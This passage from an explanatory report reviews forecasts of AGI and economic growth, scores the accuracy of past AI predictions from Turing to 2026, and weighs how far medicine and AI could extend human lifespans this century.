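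The experts had to assume rapid AI progress by 2030, followed by twenty years for businesses to use the results, and most still didn't expect 10% growth. Late arrival of AI therefore can't explain the low figures, so they must expect strong bottlenecks or slow adoption. Economists seem to agree, judging by a March 2026 survey covered in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Their median forecast was that, even with rapid AI progress, 55% of American adults would still be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025.

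Growth could also take off after 2050, and by the calculation above, LEAP's experts place half of their probability for AGI between 2050 and 2100. The best forecasts for the whole century are from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave about a 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2100. Experts gave 19% in the tournament, but 10% in the survey afterwards.

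AI researchers' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of explosive technological progress by 2077, while superforecasters gave a 3% chance to a much milder economic explosion by 2100. The forecasts may differ partly because science could advance ten times faster for years before the effect showed up in national accounts. The rest of the gap is probably disagreement between AI specialists and generalists.

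### The forecasts by milestone

| Milestone | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Probably in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |
| AI that can automate all white-collar work | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AGI for non-physical work, recognised by most of the panel | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
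| The same | LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AGI, affirmed by Nick Bostrom | Superforecasters, 2022 | 74.8% by 2100 |
| The same | Experts, 2022 | 85% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI that fully replaces human labour, or an equal transformation | Superforecasters, 2022–23 | 13% by 2070 |
| The same | Experts, 2022–23 | 25% by 2070 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
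| Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2116 |
| Superintelligence | Kokotajlo and Lifland, January 2026 | 90% by 2195 and 2165 respectively |
| Explosive technological progress | AI researchers, 2023 | 80% within 30 years of machines that beat people at every task |
| Growth of 10% or more in advanced economies in 2050 | LEAP experts, June–July 2026 | 10%, if AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
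| World growth above 15% in any year by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | About 3% |
| The same | Experts, 2022 | 10–19% |

### Who the forecasters were

AI Impacts chose its sample most transparently. It wrote to every researcher it could reach who had published at the six venues, about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. The group explains in an *FAQ* that it paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be the main ones to reply. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

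The remaining bias probably made the dates slightly too late. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level machines eleven years sooner than the other respondents. The larger problem is that most respondents are experts in building AI, not in forecasting it, and had only a few minutes for each question.

The Forecasting Research Institute selects LEAP's experts for their standing, so they are better informed but not a random sample of any profession. The economists and policy researchers among them help with questions about growth, where AI researchers have no special knowledge. The tournament's forecasters spent months on their answers, but so few answered the AGI question that replacing two or three of the AI experts could have changed that group's median substantially.

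The members of the AI Futures Project are self-selected, and people who expect AI to transform the world soon are much more likely to spend their careers forecasting it. Their agreement with each other is therefore weak evidence. Their arguments may still be good, and they follow the evidence more closely than almost all survey respondents.

How forecasters are selected affects the date they predict for human-level AI more than the probability they give it by 2100. In 2022, the experts' probability for 2050 was more than twice the superforecasters', while their probabilities for 2100 were about ten percentage points apart. The superforecasters' dates have since moved closer to the experts', and both groups' dates may still be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress over the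 previous 18 months, and that AI experts had too, but by less.

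## How accurate have forecasts of AI and the singularity been?

Forecasts of AI have been badly wrong in both directions. Several founders of the field expected human-level machines by the 1980s or 1990s, while most people who made forecasts between 2022 and 2025 expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Hardly anyone has properly scored forecasts made twenty or more years ahead, so we know little about how much to trust a predicted date late in this century.

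### Early optimism

The best-known early predictions came from people who knew the field as well as anyone.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | After five minutes of typed conversation, a computer will fool about 30% of judges | About 2000 | Language models managed it by 2024 |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
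| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1968 | Arguably 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Not yet |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | More likely than not, somebody will build an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Not yet |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating artificial intelligence will be substantially solved | Within a generation | Not by then |

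Simon and Newell had reason to be excited, because their program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica* on a computer far weaker than a modern wristwatch. But they could learn very little from early success on tidy problems about how much work remained. They correctly predicted that a computer would win at chess, but it took 39 years instead of the ten they forecast.

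Most of their colleagues were more cautious. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 18% chose twenty years or less, 19% chose fifty years and 25% chose more than fifty. (The published figures don't add up to 100%.) Those who chose fifty years, which meant 2022, did much better than Simon.

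Opinion was even more pessimistic by 2006, when about four-fifths of voters at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research said that simulating every aspect of human intelligence would take more than fifty years or never happen. Even enthusiasts underestimated some advances. Participants at a 2009 conference on AGI gave AI an even chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, but language models were passing exams for lawyers by 2023.

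### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a window with four years left. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005. In the abstract of the same essay, he made the bolder prediction that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. Nobody had created it by then, though whether the means existed is debatable. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are consistent with Vinge's 2030 date, while the answers of LEAP's experts imply that he will probably be wrong.

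Kurzweil has made far more checkable predictions. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. Adding the first two groups gives his often-quoted accuracy of 86%.

Other people have graded Kurzweil much less generously. In 2013 the AI-risk researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers assess the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and they rated about 42% as true or weakly true. In 2020 Armstrong did the same with the book's predictions for 2019, and the volunteers rated only about a quarter as true or weakly true and more than half as plainly false.

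The gap between 86% and 42% comes partly from generous readings of the predictions. For example, Kurzweil predicted a supercomputer that could do 20 million billion calculations a second by 2009. When critics objected that nobody had built one, he replied that Google's servers together amounted to one. Some other predictions, such as that people would produce most of their text by dictation, leave less room for interpretation.

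The drop from 42% to a quarter is more informative, because it compares one person's ten-year and twenty-year predictions from the same book. Many of the failures were mistakes of timing. Kurzweil expected people in 2019 to talk to their computers routinely and have relationships with automated personalities, and both became common a few years later.

Kurzweil's most important prediction is that a machine will pass a demanding version of Turing's test by 2029. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate instead of five minutes. His date seemed extreme in 1999, but he now has a fair chance of winning. A win would be impressive but only weak evidence for his prediction of a singularity in 2045, which also requires machines to keep improving explosively after passing the test.

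### Recent underestimates

The people who do best in forecasting tournaments have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 questions from the 2022 tournament described in the last section. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%, but AI reached it in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

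In October 2026, Todd scored later forecasts, including his own, against what happened over the previous 18 months. Several of the forecasts came from LEAP, which he had joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
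| METR time horizon at 80% success | LEAP medians, spring 2026: 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

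Two of Todd's five formal forecasts fell outside his stated ranges, in both cases because progress was much faster than he predicted. Most other forecasters expected even slower progress. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, making it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at, even though it was widely considered extreme.

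One of Todd's mistakes was to expect a fast trend to slow down. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether that would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. METR's two doubling times show how large the resulting error can be. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow about sixfold in 18 months, but if they double every four months, they grow about 23-fold. A forecast between the two would be about twelvefold, which is half the true figure if the faster trend continues. Hedging this way is sensible when you don't know which trend will hold, but the forecast will then be either too high or too low.

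He also misread progress on a logarithmic curve. Suppose a model scores 2% on a test and its score doubles every four months. The first doubling, to 4%, looks like a gain of only two points. Someone who expected two more points every four months would predict 10% after sixteen months, but the model would score 32%. Early gains therefore look trivial and the middle ones look sudden. As the score approaches 100%, the doubling has to slow down and the test stops being useful for measuring progress.

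Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. That forecast was higher than Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026. The respondents underestimated results on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that they also underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

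Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Moving every AI forecast earlier by the same amount would therefore be a mistake. The underestimates mostly concern what models can do and what their makers earn, and gains in these still fall some way short of a singularity.

### The mathematics of 2026

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize standing in about 2054. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040.

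AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, with a computer-checked version, that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

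Even people close to the work did not expect this result. OpenAI tried its model on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems at once, and its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. After Navier–Stokes was solved, superforecasters still gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

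An event that arrives 28 years before the median date doesn't by itself prove that the forecast was bad, because a median leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date. A better test is how much probability the forecasters put on the near future. If the chance each year had been constant, a median of 2054 would have implied about a 4% chance by September 2026. One such surprise could be bad luck, but several in a row suggest that forecasters did not understand how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

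That doesn't mean human-level AI will also arrive 28 years early, because a computer can check a proof but not most other work. As Williams points out, AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proofs are strong evidence about research whose results a machine can verify, including some AI research, and weaker evidence about everything else.

### Do people predict a singularity just in time to save themselves?

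Some sceptics suspect that people who predict a singularity do so because they hope it will save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT noticed that colleagues who had predicted that people would upload their minds into computers chose dates at about the time they themselves would turn seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau later made a similar observation. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly gave the name "Maes–Garreau law" to the claim that most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date still within the predictor's lifetime.

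Some famous forecasts fit the law quite well. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, when he would have been 84. Vinge's forecast ran to 2030, when he would have turned 86. Kurzweil's is for 2045, when he will be 97 if he lives that long, and he expects medicine to help him do so. But anyone can collect examples that fit, so the law needs testing on predictions that nobody selected for their fit.

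Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Where they could find the predictor's age, they estimated when that person would die and compared this with the predicted date. If the law were true, most of the predicted dates would be close to the predictor's expected death. Only 12 of these predictions, or 19%, were within five years of it.

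That is about what chance would produce, since a ten-year window would contain 17% of the differences if they were spread evenly over sixty years. Armstrong and Sotala did find that more than a third of predictors put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. This could easily give the impression that people pick dates to suit themselves. A 45-year-old who says "in twenty years" will probably be alive to see it, but so will most people who hear the prediction.

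A weaker version of the suspicion is that people choose some date within their lifetime, not necessarily the last one. If so, older people should give nearer dates. AI Impacts found almost no relation between age and the predicted wait in an edited version of the same database. In its 2016 survey of AI researchers, seniority did not predict timelines either.

Later surveys also provide some evidence against the law. Researchers' median date for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Changes in the respondents' life expectancy are unlikely to explain a shift that large in one year, but the release of ChatGPT might. The shift also counts against the joke that human-level AI is always 25 years away, since the wait on the same question shrank from 38 years to 24.

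A forecaster's age is a poor reason to dismiss a forecast. The tests don't rule out wishful thinking by individual forecasters, though, and they would not detect wishful thinking that made everyone's dates ten years too early, whatever their age.

### Forecasts twenty years or more ahead

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that old forecasts teach us little. Many are too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, for example, could mean a chess computer or a machine as intelligent as Einstein. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which matters because being right half the time is a good record for forecasts made with 50% confidence but a poor one for forecasts made with 90%.

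Even precise forecasts need something to compare them with. A 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, close to the true figure of about 6.1 billion, but population changes slowly and a simple trend line might have done as well. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of long-range technology forecasts to get around these problems, but its results were also hard to learn from.

In 2002 Richard Albright asked a panel to judge a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications to be correct, but fewer than half in other fields. Steady improvement in chips probably explains much of the difference. This result suggests that people can forecast decades ahead when one trend drives the results and continues, though Kahn and Wiener could not have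 known in 1967 that chips would keep improving.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has the best data on political forecasts. Muehlhauser found that expert accuracy in Tetlock's work fell towards chance, but by less than he had assumed, and that Tetlock's 2005 book contained almost no forecasts longer than five years. People nonetheless often cite the work to show that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) later scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy declined faster over time on subjects where expertise had not helped even in the short run.

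So long-range forecasting is not hopeless, but the study covers things that seldom change. A forecaster who says that a given country won't have nuclear weapons in 25 years will usually be right. A singularity would be unprecedented, so forecasters can't rely on the same default of predicting no change.

Accurate forecasts over 18 months are weak evidence of accuracy to 2100, because that period is 49 times as long and small errors compound. A forecaster who underestimates growth by 10% in every 18-month period would be too low by a factor of about 100 by 2100. The recent forecasts are also not independent tests, because benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all rose for the same reason: the same models improved faster than expected. A forecaster who guessed that one trend correctly would look good on all three measures.

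A forecast for 2100 also depends on factors such as whether research gets harder more quickly than AI improves, and whether governments intervene. Von Foerster's curve predicted population well for thirty years, before the feedback loop it assumed stopped holding.

The 2022 tournament allows a direct check of forecasts, though over only a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend line. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030, including the one on whether Bostrom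 affirms that AGI exists.

### How wording distorts the answers

Another problem with long-range surveys is that people may not have a settled probability to report. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published an experiment on the chance of human extinction by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

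The answer options in a survey can also affect its forecasts. LEAP asked its panel which of three scenarios would best match AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. A critic objected that the question had no option for anyone who expected less than that. One of the survey's authors replied that they could still choose "slow" as the closest match. That is true, but a respondent who sees this scenario described as slow may well raise their idea of normal progress.

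Surveying more people doesn't fix this problem, because the wording pushes all of them the same way. But the wording can't explain the missed forecast in mathematics. Question format shifted answers by 17 years in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and even a shift that large would only bring the forecast of 2054 forward to 2037.

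## How far could medicine extend life this century, with and without AI?

Without treatments for ageing itself, average lifespans in rich countries will probably stay below 100 this century. Several such treatments lengthen the lives of mice, and one of the most ambitious has just reached its first human patients. AI could speed up the search for more treatments, but forecasters expect even rapid AI progress to raise US life expectancy to only 95 by 2100.

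### The slowing trend

In 1990 the public-health researcher S. Jay Olshansky predicted that average life expectancy was very unlikely to pass 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues checked the prediction against death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight longest-lived countries. *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, from Olshansky's university, UIC, reports that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by only six and a half years since 1990. ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* reports that the pace had fallen from about 2.5 years per decade in 1990 to 1.5 in the 2010s, and to almost nothing in the US.

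Olshansky's team also calculated that life expectancy would rise by at most a year and a half if nobody died before the age of 50, so almost all further gains have to come from keeping older people alive. Few people now live far into old age. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that about 13% of girls and 4% of boys born in Hong Kong in 2019 can expect to reach 100, compared with 3% and 1% in the US.

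The team concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), the ageing researcher William Mair points out that nobody used any treatment designed to slow human ageing between 1990 and 2019. Data from those years therefore can't show whether such a treatment would work.

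Olshansky used period life expectancy, whereas *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) looks at how long people born in each year live. It uses six methods to forecast the remaining lives of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. From 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. Had that continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The six methods give gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, 37–52% slower than before, and in these forecasts no group born by 2000 reaches an average of 100.

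More than half of the slowdown comes from deaths among children under five, which are now so rare in rich countries that preventing more of them would add little. Even when Andrade and colleagues assumed that death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast, the gain rose only to 0.32 years.

They also tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are already known. Some methods gave forecasts that were too low. The worst was 2.4 years too low on average, enough to explain about four-fifths of the shortfall it forecasts for the next twenty birth years. The most accurate was off by about four months and still forecasts a clear slowdown, so the slowdown is probably real, though it may be milder than some of the methods forecast. All six methods extend past trends in death rates, so none could account for a future treatment for ageing.

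Regional data make a hard biological ceiling on life expectancy look less likely. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions of Western Europe. Average gains in life expectancy fell from about 100 days a year in the 1990s to 55 by 2019 for men, and from 72 to 35 for women. But in the top tenth of regions, men still gained 77 days a year in the 2010s and women 44, only moderately less than in the 1990s. Much of the slowdown came from poorly performing regions that stopped catching up. At 77 days a year, adding a decade to men's life expectancy would take about 47 years.

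### Why curing one disease adds so little

Curing one disease adds few years because death rates double about every eight years of adult age, a pattern called the Gompertz law (Gavrilov and Gavrilova, 2019, *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*). If medicine halved the death rate at every age, each of us would face the risk that someone eight years younger faces today and would live only about eight years longer.

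More generally, if medicine removes a fraction f of the risk at every age, people gain about 8 × log₂(1/(1 − f)) years.

| Cut in death rates at every age | Approximate years gained |
|---|---|
| 18% | 2.3 |
| 31% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 99% | 53 |

The first two rows roughly correspond to curing cancer and curing heart disease, and detailed calculations give similar answers. In the 1970s, cancer caused 18% of American deaths. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated?*, calculated that eradicating cancer would add just under 2.3 years to the lives of American men. Around 2000, Americans had a 31% chance of dying of heart disease, and *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* estimates that eliminating it would add almost four years.

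Keyfitz considered such figures upper limits because they assume that people saved from cancer are otherwise as healthy as everyone else their age, when they are probably frailer. Earlier medical advances added far more life because they saved young people, such as women in childbirth, who could then expect to live for decades. A man cured of cancer at 80 may have a heart attack at 83.

Death rates from the remaining major causes also rise together with age. *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* finds that death rates from heart disease and cancer increase by about 10% with each year of age. New cases of cancer and stroke double with age about as quickly as death rates do, which *Hacking Aging* takes as a sign that a single process, ageing, drives them all. Keyfitz had already suspected this, and wrote that ageing itself might be the proper target.

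### Slowing or repairing ageing

As we get older, our cells accumulate damage faster than the body repairs it. DNA mutates, stem cells wear out, and some cells stop dividing but stay in place and inflame the tissue around them. Cells also lose some of the chemical marks that control which genes they use.

A treatment that slowed ageing would make this damage build up more slowly, so death rates would take longer to double. If they doubled every ten years from the age of 30 instead of every eight, a 92-year-old would face about the risk that an 80-year-old faces now. A treatment that repaired damage could help people who are already old. Restoring a 70-year-old to the condition of a 60-year-old would more than halve that person's risk of dying.

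Medicine does not seem to have slowed ageing so far. *Compensation Effect of Mortality* (Gavrilova and Gavrilov, 2019) analysed death rates in 241 countries and regions. Healthier populations have lower death rates in early adulthood, but their rates then rise faster with age, and death rates converge across populations at around age 95. That age has hardly changed since before the 1960s, despite large falls in mortality.

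But no law of nature requires death rates to double every eight years. In some species they rise very slowly or stay level for long periods. Scientists can also slow ageing in worms, flies and mice by feeding them 20–30% less. Mair explains that evolution favours animals that can delay reproduction during a famine and maintain their bodies until food returns.

Treatments that extend life in mice may extend it proportionally much less in people. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey argues that a long-lived species would not gain much more time from them than a short-lived one. A mouse that lives 20% longer gains about six months. If de Grey is right, a person on the same treatment might gain little more than that, rather than the sixteen years that a 20% increase would add.

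### The leading treatments in 2026

Rapamycin, a drug doctors give to transplant patients, blocks part of the system cells use to sense nutrients, so it imitates some effects of eating less. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, counts it among treatments that delay age-related disease in animals and extend their maximum lifespan. In 2009 three American laboratories gave it to mice already 20 months old, and the age by which 90% of them had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. In 2025 a European team combined it with the cancer drug trametinib and extended the median lifespan of mice by about 30%.

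There is much less evidence in people. In PEARL, a year-long trial published in 2025, weekly rapamycin did not reduce abdominal fat, the main outcome. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain, but the trial was far too short and small to measure an effect on lifespan.

A second approach is to kill senescent cells, which *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* describes as "zombie-like" cells that no longer work and release inflammatory signals. In 2018 researchers gave very old mice a combination of dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, and quercetin, a plant compound. After treatment began, these mice lived 36% longer than untreated mice. In a 20-week trial in older women, the same combination did not reduce bone breakdown.

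Partial cellular reprogramming is more ambitious, because it aims to make old cells young again. Shinya Yamanaka discovered that four genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. In a living body, this would destroy the cell's identity and could cause tumours. Researchers therefore leave out the gene most closely linked to cancer and switch on the other three for a limited time. In a 2024 experiment, this treatment roughly doubled the time that very old mice had left to live, though only from about nine weeks to eighteen.

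The first human trial began in the first half of 2026. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported that the first participant had received ER-100, a gene therapy from the Boston company Life Biosciences. Doctors inject it into the eye, and the patient takes an antibiotic every day for eight weeks to switch the genes on. On 8 October the company presented results from three people with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Two showed early signs of better vision and none had serious side effects, according to the Chinese outlet 红星新闻's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026). An independent safety committee then allowed the company to triple the dose for the next group.

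This is encouraging about safety but weak evidence that the therapy works, because scores on vision tests vary from one visit to the next, and two patients out of three could easily improve by chance. Park (2026) is right to say "may" in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*. The eye is also an unusually easy place to start, because it is small and doctors can inject it directly. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer cell biologist, doubts that anyone can safely do the same throughout the body, where reprogramming a few cells slightly too much might start a tumour.

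### Escape velocity

De Grey (2004) argues in *Escape Velocity* that the first life-extension treatments only have to keep people alive until better ones arrive. If the first generation made healthy lives 30% longer, recipients would have about 20 more years in which scientists could develop the second generation, and so on.

He also worked out how fast medicine would have to improve to stop your risk of dying from rising as you age. That risk grows by roughly 10% with each year of age, so medicine would have to cut death rates at every age by about the same proportion each year. If death rates double every eight years of age, medicine has to halve them every eight years, a fall of 8.3% a year.

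Take a 70-year-old with a 2% chance of dying this year. The table shows this person's yearly risk at later ages.

| Age | No medical progress | Death rates fall 2% a year | Death rates halve every 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 78 | 4% | 3.4% | 2% |
| 86 | 8% | 5.8% | 2% |
| 94 | 16% | 9.9% | 2% |
| 102 | 32% | 16.8% | 2% |

A person whose risk of dying stays at 2% a year lives another 50 years on average. For a 30-year-old whose risk stayed at 0.1% a year, the average would be another 1,000 years. This is why de Grey thinks the first person to reach 1,000 may be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. Someone slightly too old when the treatments arrive would spend many years at high risk, while someone slightly younger would never become frail.

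The arithmetic is sound, but progress among adults has never come close to the required pace. Gains of 1.5 years per decade correspond to death rates falling by about 1.3% a year, so medicine would have to improve more than six times as fast. Kurzweil's claim that we already gain four months a year also looks too high, because the leading countries gained less than two months a year in the 2010s.

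The name "escape velocity" also makes the idea sound more secure than it is. Engineers can calculate in advance how fast a rocket must go to leave the Earth, and it can turn its engines off once it reaches that speed. Medicine would have to keep finding new advances. If remaining life expectancy rose by more than a year in 2040, we would not know whether it would do so again in 2041. The process would be more like Moore's law, a trend in computer chips that lasted for decades because engineers kept finding new improvements, and then slowed. Each generation of treatments would also have to deal with whatever kills people at 130 or 150, which is unknown because nobody has lived that long.

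De Grey's forecast shows how hard it is to predict such progress. In 2004 he saw a high probability that scientists could triple the remaining lifespan of mice within ten years, starting treatment two-thirds of the way through the animals' normal lifespan, if the field got about $100 million a year. Nobody had done so by 2014, but the field never got that money. He was more cautious about people, and thought effective treatments were at least 25 years away and possibly 100.

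### What AI could add

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150, and noted that life expectancy had already roughly doubled in the twentieth century.

That is a poor precedent because much of the earlier doubling came from preventing child deaths. Raising life expectancy from 75 to 150 by lowering death rates alone would mean dividing them by more than 600 at every age. Lives of 150 years would therefore require treatments that change ageing itself.

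Amodei's claim about speed is easier to defend, and would matter a great deal if true. At the pace of the 2010s, a century of progress adds 15 years to life expectancy. Fitting that century into ten years would add 1.5 years per year, which exceeds the one year per year needed for escape velocity. Fitting 50 years of progress into ten would add only 0.75 years per year. Even in the faster case, people would keep putting off death from aging only if progress continued after those ten years.

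*Artificial intelligence in life extension* (Batin, Turchin and colleagues, 2017) describes three stages, each of which helps people survive until the next. In the first, narrow AI, the kind that existed in 2017, finds combinations of drugs that slow ageing, measures how fast individuals are ageing and tailors treatment to them. In the second, human-level AI would work more closely with the body, through brain implants and assistants that diagnose and treat illness by themselves. In the third, superintelligence might eventually copy minds into computers or build bodies from microscopic machines. The first stage is under way, but the third is speculative, and even if copying a mind were possible, philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be you.

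The main obstacle is that trials have to wait for people to age, which AI cannot speed up. If a drug cut death rates by 20%, which is worth about two and a half years of life, researchers would have to enrol roughly 6,000 seventy-year-olds to detect the effect reliably within five years. If it halved death rates, about 800 would be enough. Trials are therefore a bigger obstacle to a series of modest improvements than to a single powerful treatment. But at escape velocity medicine has to halve death rates every eight years, and a five-year trial would take up most of that time unless researchers tested several generations of treatments at once.

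Researchers could get round this by measuring biological age instead of waiting for people to die. Mair says scientists can already test whether someone is ageing faster or slower than normal. Such a test could show within months that a drug had changed a marker in the blood, but regulators would still need evidence that people with the better marker live longer.

Kurzweil (2024), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, expects computer simulations to produce some of the key safety and efficacy data in hours by the end of the 2020s. He predicted that the most diligent people would reach escape velocity around 2030, two years earlier than in his more recent interview. Simulations could rule out bad drugs before anyone takes them. To replace long trials, though, they would have to predict a new drug's effects on the whole body over decades, and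 the data to build and check such a model barely exist.

Data on the very old are especially poor. Gavrilov and Gavrilova checked 930 American records of people who had supposedly lived to 106 or more, and could not confirm the age in 35% of the cases at 109 and above. AI can't learn much about extreme old age from so few people when about a third of the records at the highest ages may be wrong.

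New treatments also have to reach patients. In its July 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many people would die in 2050 of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered by AI would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems already keep people from getting existing treatments. Some thought AI might help more by reducing poverty.

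### What forecasters expect by 2100

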